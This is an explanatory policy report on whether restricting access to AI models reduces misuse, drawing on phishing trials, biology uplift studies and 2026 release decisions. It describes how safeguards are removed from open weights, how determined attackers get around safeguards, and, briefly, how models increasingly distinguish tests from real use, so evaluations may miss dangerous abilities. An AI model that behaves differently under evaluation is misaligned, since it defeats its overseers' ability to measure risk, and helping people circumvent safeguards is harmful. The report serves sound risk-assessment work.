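# When restricting access to AI models limits misuse

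## What it means to restrict access to an AI model

An access restriction is any rule or technical measure that decides who may use an AI model, or which of its abilities they may use. Developers restrict access for both commercial and safety reasons, but this report is about restrictions meant to prevent misuse. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". Examples include a fraudster using a model to write scam emails, a hacker using one to search for flaws in a bank's software, and, rarely, someone seeking help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes accidents and incompetence. A developer's options for preventing misuse depend first on who has a copy of the model.

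### Weights, and who holds them

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these weights until the model does better on an enormous collection of examples. The first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files that cost almost nothing to copy, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

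A developer can keep a model's weights private or publish them. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface and receive answers, but never the weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Many people call such models "open source", but this usually overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most developers keep back the training data or much of the code.

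Hosted and open-weight models differ most after release. The provider of a hosted model can monitor its use, close the accounts of people who break the rules, limit the number of requests, tighten a filter overnight or shut the model down. A developer who publishes a model's weights loses nearly all of these controls. The developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and Bengio and colleagues call the release irreversible. Websites that distribute models can remove a dangerous one, which deters casual users, but determined users will find another copy. Safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests are also far easier to remove once a user has the weights. Licences do little to make up for the lost controls. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

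Hosting a model lets its developer control access only while the weights remain private. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

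### Forms of restriction, from weakest to strongest

The mildest restriction applies to every user. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, adds filters that check inputs and outputs, and monitors for abuse. Anyone may use the model, but the developer intends to block some of its abilities for all users.

Developers can also restrict access by checking users' identities. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers adopt "Know Your Customer" procedures, which banks use to verify who their clients are, and compare users with lists of known scammers or of organisations under government sanctions. Such a check does not have to change what the model will do for users who pass.

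A trusted-access programme lets vetted users do things with a model that the public can't. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The public gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified security workers get the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. A smaller group, under stronger verification and account controls, gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which will also help with authorised attacks on a client's systems, a standard way to test defences. OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and trained it mainly to be more permissive, so the programme mostly restricts which requests the model will accept from each group.

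Staged release restricts access temporarily. The developer begins with a weaker version of the model, or with a small group of users, and widens access as it learns what people do with the model. Withholding a model means letting no outsider use it; Bengio and colleagues give Google's Flamingo as an example. In practice, developers often still give a few outsiders access. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, but supplied it to a limited group of defenders and makers of critical software.

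Governments can also restrict the release or export of models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework, described as voluntary, for the federal government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that later that month, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. The Center for American Progress calls the result effectively a licensing regime, although the order explicitly stated that it was not intended to create one.

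Export controls on models are newer than those on chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, as the Harvard Law Review recounts. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. Lawfare describes this as the first American export control on an AI model itself. The order lasted less than three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

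This ranking reflects how much access each measure cuts off, which is a poor guide to how much misuse it prevents. A good filter on a popular model may prevent more harm than a ban with loopholes. Even the strongest government order works only if someone can carry it out. Anthropic could switch off a hosted model in an evening, but no company could have done the same for weights already on thousands of private machines.

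### Restricting a person and restricting an ability

Anderljung and Hazell distinguish usage restrictions, which make it hard for anyone to use a model for a given purpose, from user restrictions, which keep particular people from using it. For example, a developer that does not want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives this example and argues that the second approach suits hosted models much better, because a provider can set rules for its customers and see whether they follow them.

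Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an example of both ideas applied to a single underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone in June 2026, with separate AI systems screening the requests. When these systems detect a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 is the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, offered to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. A provider can thus give people only the abilities they have a use for, so that a vetted virologist gets help with biology but not with hacking.

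Blocking an ability also blocks honest users who need it, and in hacking and biology, honest and dishonest users often ask the same question. Anthropic acknowledged that it had set Fable 5's safeguards strictly enough to catch some harmless requests, and sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model, so that it could release the new one sooner. Anderljung and Hazell call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, since a restriction may reduce use more than it reduces misuse. They think restrictions on capabilities are warranted when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene.

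Blocking a person requires knowing who the person is. The order of 12 June restricted access by nationality alone. It covered foreigners living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, according to Hoefer (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone. This case does not show how well vetting works when a provider has had time to prepare.

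### From intent to harm

A model's answer leads to harm only if someone wants to do harm, makes a plan, has or finds the skill to carry it out, obtains the materials and acts, and if the act reaches its victims before anyone stops it. Anderljung and Hazell describe a shorter version, the Misuse Chain, in which an actor acquires capabilities, some of them from AI, and misuses them, which results in harm. Access restrictions work on the first step, the acquisition of capabilities.

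A criminal gang that wants to extort money from a hospital has to pick its target, find a weakness in the hospital's software, set up the accounts and servers it will work from, break in and lock the records. The harm comes when doctors cannot treat patients or the hospital pays. Nearly every step happens on a computer, so a capable model might help with nearly all of them. Bengio and colleagues mention a case from November 2025 in which, according to an AI developer, an attacker automated 80 to 90% of the effort of an intrusion and relied on people for the critical decisions.

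A biological attack also takes several steps, but more of the work is physical. The attacker must choose a disease agent, learn how to work with it, acquire the organism and the equipment, succeed in the laboratory and release the result. Doctors and public health authorities may still contain the outbreak. A model can explain and advise, but it cannot provide a laboratory. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think that equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of the procedures remain serious obstacles for a novice. Others think that models already make the work somewhat easier than the internet alone does.

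A model's uplift along such a chain is how much it improves an attacker's chance of success compared with the next best tool. A model that only repeats what any search engine would turn up gives little uplift, even if the information is alarming. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the equivalent comparison is marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptably small amount of risk, can add up to a large increase.

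The uplift a model gives an attacker depends on the available alternatives, which change over time. Substitution is when an attacker who is denied one model, tool or helper switches to another. Ordinary customers also switch, and sellers market to those who do. The day after the American order of June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and, according to Lawfare, marketed it on the promise of borderless access. Substitutes become available through diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. A restriction on one hosted model may therefore limit misuse considerably in its first month but very little a year later.

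### From GPT-2 to the withheld models of 2026

OpenAI ran the first well-known experiment in restricting a language model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers set during training). It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and produce abusive posts in bulk. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. During those nine months, four outside research organisations studied the model and OpenAI watched public forums for signs of abuse.

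In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own account of its delayed release of GPT-2, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) found some discussion of misuse but no progress towards it, and the people discussing it showed little technical understanding. They conceded that states and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. We cannot tell from this case whether the delay prevented any misuse, because there may have been little to prevent. Others were able to catch up quickly. Students at two universities replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still holding back the full model, and one group published its version, partly to prove that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released a small version.

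With GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI kept the weights private and let approved users access the model over the internet, under rules about what they could build. Shevlane took this as an early example of what he called structured access, a controlled interaction between user and system that prevents both harmful use and attempts to escape the controls by modifying or rebuilding the system. In his view, GPT-2 did not qualify because OpenAI had only chosen which information to disclose. Disclosure is a poor way to control a technology with good and bad uses, because any information that enables the good uses also enables bad ones. Information also spreads easily and can't be taken back. A hosted model avoids these problems because people can use it without getting the information needed to make another.

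An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say in how others do. The reply is fair up to a point, but people would then have to trust whoever writes the rules instead of the company.

OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared what a rather clumsy text generator might do. In 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because the model was already adept at finding flaws in real software. Within three months, the American government was deciding who could use both companies' newest models. OpenAI complied with this process for GPT-5.6 Sol, but said in a statement quoted by O'Brien that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

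## When one step in an attack is a bottleneck

The gang in the earlier example has to complete every essential step to extort money from the hospital, so reliably blocking any one of those steps stops the attack. Withholding an AI model from the gang hinders only the steps the model would have helped with. This matters most if one of them is a bottleneck, meaning a step where blocking or slowing the attacker substantially reduces how often the attack succeeds.

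Researchers have looked for bottlenecks by measuring the resources each step takes and the attacker's chance of passing it. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, define a bottleneck as a stage that presents "significant hurdles for the attacker". They used incident records and expert interviews to judge how much time, effort and knowledge each stage demanded in seven common types of cyberattack. According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the DeepMind team counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack. Murray and colleagues put more weight on how likely the attacker is to pass each step, which they think may suit more kinds of risk. The two measures can give different results. For example,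 a step that takes months of work but always succeeds limits how many attacks an attacker can attempt, but it is a bottleneck only by the first measure.

### Necessary, binding and controllable steps

A step in an attack is a bottleneck, or binding, if attacks mostly fail or stall there, so that making the step easier would lead to many more successful attacks. People sometimes also use "bottleneck" for a step that is only necessary or controllable. A step is necessary if the attack cannot succeed without it. It is controllable if someone other than the attacker can observe and block it, which makes it a chokepoint.

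Sending the hospital a ransom demand is necessary but not binding, because anyone can open an email account. Finding a flaw in the hospital's software may well be binding, but the gang can do it on its own computers, where nobody else can see it. A bank can observe and block a ransom payment, but this achieves little if the hospital can pay in cryptocurrency instead.

If every step is necessary, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of passing each step. If the gang already passes a step 95% of the time, a perfect tool for that step would raise its overall success by only about 5%, but if it passes the step 5% of the time, the tool would multiply its overall success by 20. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack with and without AI.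 To save effort, they did not ask their experts how AI would change steps that attackers already pass at least 85% of the time.

Blocking a step directly can achieve more than withholding a tool for it. If email providers could refuse accounts to every criminal, getting an account would go from easy to hard for them. Withholding an AI model removes only the model's help, so the step becomes only as hard as it is with the next best tool. Restricting access therefore works only when a step is hard without the model and much easier with it.

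In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give enriched uranium as an example of a real bottleneck. It is a physical material, and nuclear weapons are hard to build without it. Even so, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, because the core techniques are common knowledge and rivals can match the best models within months. This is a good reason not to rely on restriction for years, but a weaker objection to restriction for a few months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

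The bottleneck can also change quickly. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges chosen to match the bottlenecks they had found. It solved 11, and its success rate at exploiting software flaws was about 6%. They concluded that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale, but warned of a "cost collapse" at stages that had limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. Discovering a previously unknown flaw, for example, could take an expert months. Little more than a year later, Mythos Preview was adept at finding such flaws. Once flaws are easy to find, some other step will do more to hold attackers back.

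### Four conditions for restriction to work

The argument for restricting access to a model has four premises:

1. The model gives attackers a large uplift.
2. Few sources supply the ability.
3. The supplier can exclude attackers.
4. Excluded attackers cannot readily find a substitute.

If all of these conditions hold, most attackers have to attempt a hard step without the help that would have made it easy, so fewer succeed.

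Restricting access to a model does little to stop attackers who barely need it. For example, a fraudster who writes fluent English can manage without a model that corrects grammar. Restricting that model may prevent almost no fraud, even if the restriction blocks access as intended.

If many sources supply the ability, no single supplier can restrict it. If one company turns an attacker away, the attacker can open an account with another, so the companies would have to act together or a government would have to compel them. Publishing a model's weights has the same effect as adding thousands of suppliers.

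If the supplier cannot tell attackers from other customers, or cannot keep the weights secure, the restriction mostly affects honest people, because attackers can lie on the application form, borrow a vetted user's account or get a stolen copy of the model.

Even a sole supplier with perfect vetting may prevent few attacks if attackers have other ways to complete the step. They can hire a skilled person, or buy stolen passwords instead of looking for a flaw. Murray and colleagues include such alternatives in their calculations. If an attacker can try two independent methods, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 75%. Blocking one method completely lowers that to 50%, which prevents only a third of the successes.

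### How much harm a restriction averts: an illustration

A simple formula shows how these conditions combine. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the real values for any model are uncertain.

Suppose that at first every attacker can use the model. An attacker passes the step with probability q₁ using the model and q₀ using the next best tool. A restriction then denies the model to a share d of attackers, and a share s of those find a substitute that is just as good. A share d(1 − s) of all attackers must therefore use the next best tool and pass with probability q₀, while the rest still pass with probability q₁.

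Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance of passing this step, times the chance of passing all the others, times the harm that a successful attack does. Let K stand for everything in that product except the chance of passing this step. Then:

- Harm before the restriction is Kq₁.
- Harm after it is K[(1 − d(1 − s))q₁ + d(1 − s)q₀].
- The difference is Kd(1 − s)(q₁ − q₀).

Dividing the difference by the original harm gives the proportion of harm averted:

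**d(1 − s)(1 − q₀/q₁)**

The ratio q₀/q₁ reflects how much the model contributes to the attacker's chances. It is close to 0 if the model matters a lot and close to 1 if it hardly matters. The supplier's ability to exclude attackers is d, while s depends on the number of other sources and the ease of substitution. A substitute that is better than nothing but worse than the model counts towards q₀ rather than s.

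| Case | d | s | q₀/q₁ | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model adds much, substitutes are rare | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 73% |
| Model adds little, substitutes are rare | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8% |
| Model adds much, substitutes are common | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 16% |

The supplier turns away nine in ten attackers in all three cases, so a company that announced only this figure would tell us very little about how much harm it had prevented. The share of harm averted is the product of the three factors, so it can never exceed the smallest of them. Moderate weaknesses also compound, so if each factor is 0.7, the restriction averts only about a third of the harm.

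In their study of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues similarly multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. They suggest also multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI's abilities, which here would be 1 − d(1 − s). They left this factor out in 2025, which amounts to setting d to zero, because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards on leading models.

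K includes the chances of passing the other steps, and it cancels from the proportion of harm averted but not from the amount. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, each success does $1 million of damage and q₁ is 50%. If attackers have a 10% chance of getting through all the other steps, the expected damage is $50 million a year, and the restriction in the first row of the table averts about $36 million of it. If good defences at the other steps cut that 10% to 1%, the restriction still averts 73% of the damage, but that is only $3.6 million a year. A restriction that averts a modest proportion of the harm may be well worth having if one successful attack could kill thousands of people.

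To assess the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, Anderljung and Hazell propose comparing the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use, and considering how much more strongly a restriction affects misuse than legitimate use. If the value of legitimate use is ten times the harm from misuse, averting 73% of the harm justifies losing at most 7.3% of the benefit, and averting 8% justifies losing at most 0.8%. In their summary, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, they add that measures usually become less targeted the earlier they act.

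The proportion averted may also change suddenly. If someone leaks the weights, s might jump from 0.1 to nearly 1, and a restriction that averted 73% of the harm would avert almost none. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, warns that relying on restriction leaves society exposed to such shocks. A defence that halves the attackers' chances at a later step would still halve the harm after a leak. Before the leak, the two measures together would have cut the original harm by about 86%. This is a strong argument for combining restriction with other defences.

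### What the formula leaves out

Restricting access averts less harm when attackers can try again. In the first case in the table, q₁ is 50% and q₀ is 5%. If each attacker has a single target and ten independent tries, an attacker with the model almost always gets through, and one without it has a 40% chance. The restriction then averts 48% of the harm instead of 73%. With 50 tries, it averts only 6%. Retries matter less if each failure risks arrest or uses up scarce materials, and they don't help attackers who lack some skill and will fail in the same way every time. Retries also don't change the result for a fraudster who wants as many victims as possible, because the formula already counts each try as a new attempt at harm.

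The steps may also depend on each other. Murray and colleagues allow for this by asking experts how likely an attacker is to pass a step after passing the one before. Dependence alone doesn't invalidate the formula, but the other steps cancel only if attackers' chances of passing them are the same with and without the model. That is doubtful, because people who can pass a hard step unaided are probably more skilled than those who need the model's help, and so more likely to finish the attack. If they are three times as likely to finish, the restriction in the first case averts 57% of the harm, because many of the people it stops would have failed later anyway.

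Restricting a general-purpose model can be more valuable than the formula implies, because the model may help with several steps. Suppose it doubles an attacker's chances at each of three steps. None of them looks like much of a bottleneck. With d at 0.9 and s at 0.1, denying help with one step would avert about 40% of the harm, while denying the whole model would avert 71%, since attackers would lose an eightfold advantage. If we look for a single decisive step, we may therefore underrate restrictions on a model that is moderately useful at every step.

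Access can affect how many people attempt an attack. An attack that used to take a week may now take an hour, or beginners may attempt a task that once required a specialist. If attackers without the model make only a fraction n as many attempts as they would with it, the last factor in the formula becomes 1 − nq₀/q₁. In the second case, where the model adds little to the chance of success, setting n at one half raises the harm averted from 8% to 45%. Murray and colleagues estimated both effects and found that neither the quantity of attacks nor their quality consistently explained the increase in risk. These estimates are tentative, because nine human experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios and a language model playing five different experts assessed the rest. They advise against basing decisions on the numbers.

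They also point out a difficulty with entirely new attacks, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium plant. If nobody attempts these without AI, n is zero, and a restriction averts 81% of the harm in the second case as well as the first. But the number of people who would try with AI has to be guessed, because there are no past attacks to base an estimate on.

Finally, the formula treats all attackers alike, although an inconvenience that deters a bored teenager will not deter an intelligence service. Suppose that 90 of every 100 attackers are casual and cause 20% of the harm, while the ten professionals cause the rest. An identity check that stops every casual attacker and no professional has a d of 0.9 and an s of zero. With q₀/q₁ at 0.1, the formula predicts that the check averts 81% of the harm, but it actually averts 18%. So d and s should measure shares of the expected harm, not of attackers.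 The casual attackers may still be worth stopping. Anderljung and Hazell argue that, for software that could design poisons, having fewer people able to cause harm is desirable even if some can train a system of their own. Their argument is especially plausible when one success by an amateur would be a disaster.

### Phishing: when writing is not the hard part

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link, opening an infected attachment or giving away a password. Language models write good emails, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that keeping criminals away from the models would not reduce phishing, because "phishing emails are just regular emails". A message might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to open a document. The text is harmless, and the model has no access to the malicious attachment or web page. A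 model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails.

This argument is mainly about whether a supplier can block misuse without also blocking legitimate use. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the provider of a hosted model can tell the two apart more easily if it reviews an account's whole history, because hundreds of requests reveal more than a single request. The threat of losing the account or facing prosecution may also deter some people.

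Later that year, they and several colleagues also argued in the journal *Science* that "the key bottleneck for spear phishing is not generally the text of emails" (quoted in Princeton Engineering's *For AI, secrecy often doesn’t improve security*). Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its recipient, and they argued that the main defence against it is the protection built into email services, browsers and operating systems. This argument combines two points that the formula separates. If criminals could already write convincing emails, q₀/q₁ is close to 1 and a restriction averts a small proportion of the harm. If later safeguards catch most of the emails, there is less harm to avert, but the proportion averted stays the same unless the safeguards catch one kind of email more often than the other.

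The evidence supports the claim about writing when the emails are generic. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. When everyone received the same message, 3.9% clicked on the link, and it made no difference whether a person or a language model had written it. A language model therefore gives almost no help to a criminal who sends everyone the same message.

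Spear phishing used to be expensive because someone had to research each victim. Models can now do that research as well as write the emails. When models automatically personalised emails using public information about each recipient, 10.0% of recipients clicked, and each email cost about three cents. Emails that people personalised by hand got clicks from 24.2%, but people could not have written to thousands of recipients in the same way. If a model could produce 100 emails in the time a fraudster takes to write one by hand, the model's emails would get about 40 times as many clicks, despite being less than half as persuasive. Czybik and colleagues cite a security company's estimate that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches.

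The gap between people and models may also be smaller than this trial suggests. In a trial with 101 participants, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found that fully automated emails did as well as those by human experts, with 54% of recipients clicking on each, against 12% in a control group. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the larger trial, says in its announcement *AI Goes Phishing* (2026) that its results may understate the danger because the models were simple and the participants had security training and knew they were in a study.

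In the larger trial, q₀/q₁ was 3.9/10.0, or 0.39, for a criminal who would otherwise send generic emails. If a restriction excluded 90% of such criminals and only a tenth of them found a substitute, it would avert 49% of the clicks. But Czybik and colleagues ran the whole experiment on open-weight models. If 95% of the excluded criminals downloaded one, the restriction would avert only about 3% of the clicks. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is therefore right for phishing, and defences belong mainly in email systems and payments. A restriction fails mostly because criminals can get the same help elsewhere for free. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that writing is easy explains only part of the failure, since models do make personalised phishing far cheaper.

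Restriction may still work against some kinds of misuse. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions too. They think developers should train models to refuse to produce sexual images of children. Generating such an image is harmful whatever anyone does with it afterwards, whereas a phishing email does harm only if it gets past the filters and someone clicks.

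## How much a model adds to what an attacker can already do

Researchers could measure a model's uplift in phishing directly by sending people test emails. They can't run the same experiment with a biological weapon, so they have to estimate uplift from exam questions, volunteers doing harmless laboratory work, and the cases of misuse that companies and governments happen to catch.

### How researchers measure uplift

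The cheapest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that lets researchers compare a model's score with that of experts. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but it tests the model alone, so it does not show whether an untrained person would ask the right questions, notice a wrong answer or manage to follow a right one. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

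Developers also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists work through a harmful scenario with the model and judge how much it helped. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) lists this as one of three main ways to test for misuse, alongside automated tests and human uplift trials. The panels have relevant expertise, but they are small and usually have no comparison group.

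In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to two groups, one allowed to use a model and one not, and give both the same task. Any difference too large to be chance is then due to the model. Such trials are slow. The one described below cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and METR counted four new leading models released while it ran. Few developers had tried one by the middle of 2025. Of seven companies in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had run one, in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon.

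Reports of real misuse describe real attackers with real targets, but they cannot show what those attackers would have achieved without the model. They also leave out attackers who were not detected.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of hands-on biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Four in five were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. A random draw then gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use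 the internet but no language models. The companies' safety filters were off, so the trial tested what the models could do rather than the help they would normally give.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of people in each group who completed all three core tasks. The researchers also measured success at individual tasks, the time taken, and how far people got on unfinished tasks.

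Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance, so the trial found no sign that the models helped novices finish the tasks.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

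Very few people finished the core tasks, which limits what we can conclude from the main result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They therefore also fitted a statistical model that pooled the evidence from all five tasks. It estimated that access to language models made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 1.32 is right, the previous section's formula implies that even a fully effective restriction would prevent only about 24% of the successes by such novices. At the top of the range it would prevent 57%, and at the bottom, access to the models made people less likely to succeed.

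Most experts had expected models to help more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 people with strong records in forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The survey forecasts that Hong and colleagues cite are success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do without models and how much models would help them. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results.

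The trial's most obvious limit is that it used older models. Participants began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in August. Several generations of models have followed. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, because participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks, so 5 or 6% is probably far too high an estimate of how often a novice would succeed in a real project. But the ratio between the two groups' success rates could well be higher with today's models.

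### Knowledge on a screen and work at a bench

Another trial using models of about the same age had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The samples were small, with ten people from outside the sciences answering the written questions and 47 people with technical backgrounds doing the programming tasks.

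Models provide knowledge, but novices also lack manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it. However, growing cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher, turned out to be the easiest of the core tasks. Participants struggled more with a task that depended on planning and analysis, for which the models often gave them wrong answers. Better models could avoid such errors. If wrong answers held the novices back more than lack of manual skill did, uplift in the laboratory may already be a good deal higher than it was in 2025.

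The novices may also have used the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. People may get better at using models even if the models don't improve. But Hong and colleagues found that the heaviest users were no more likely than others to succeed at growing cells, so practice alone may not be enough.

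### What developers decided in 2026

Developers cannot wait a year for a trial before each release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI, for example, did this with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence of such help.

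Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

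Anthropic made the same two decisions about Mythos 5.1 in September. The evidence in its *System Card* (2026) comes largely from red-teaming. Biology experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0.

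Anthropic also described an exercise in which biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Some teams had specialists in plant disease, and others had only general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. This suggests that a trained biologist can use a model to do good work outside their own field, although nobody tested the plans in a laboratory and no comparison group worked without the model.

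These decisions are consistent with the trial of 153 novices. Hong and colleagues looked for evidence that models help, whereas Anthropic applies its safeguards when it cannot rule out that they do. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes the CB-1 threshold, and treats the model as if it did. That is a sensible way to handle a risk of mass death, but it makes a threshold decision weak evidence of how much a model helps an attacker.

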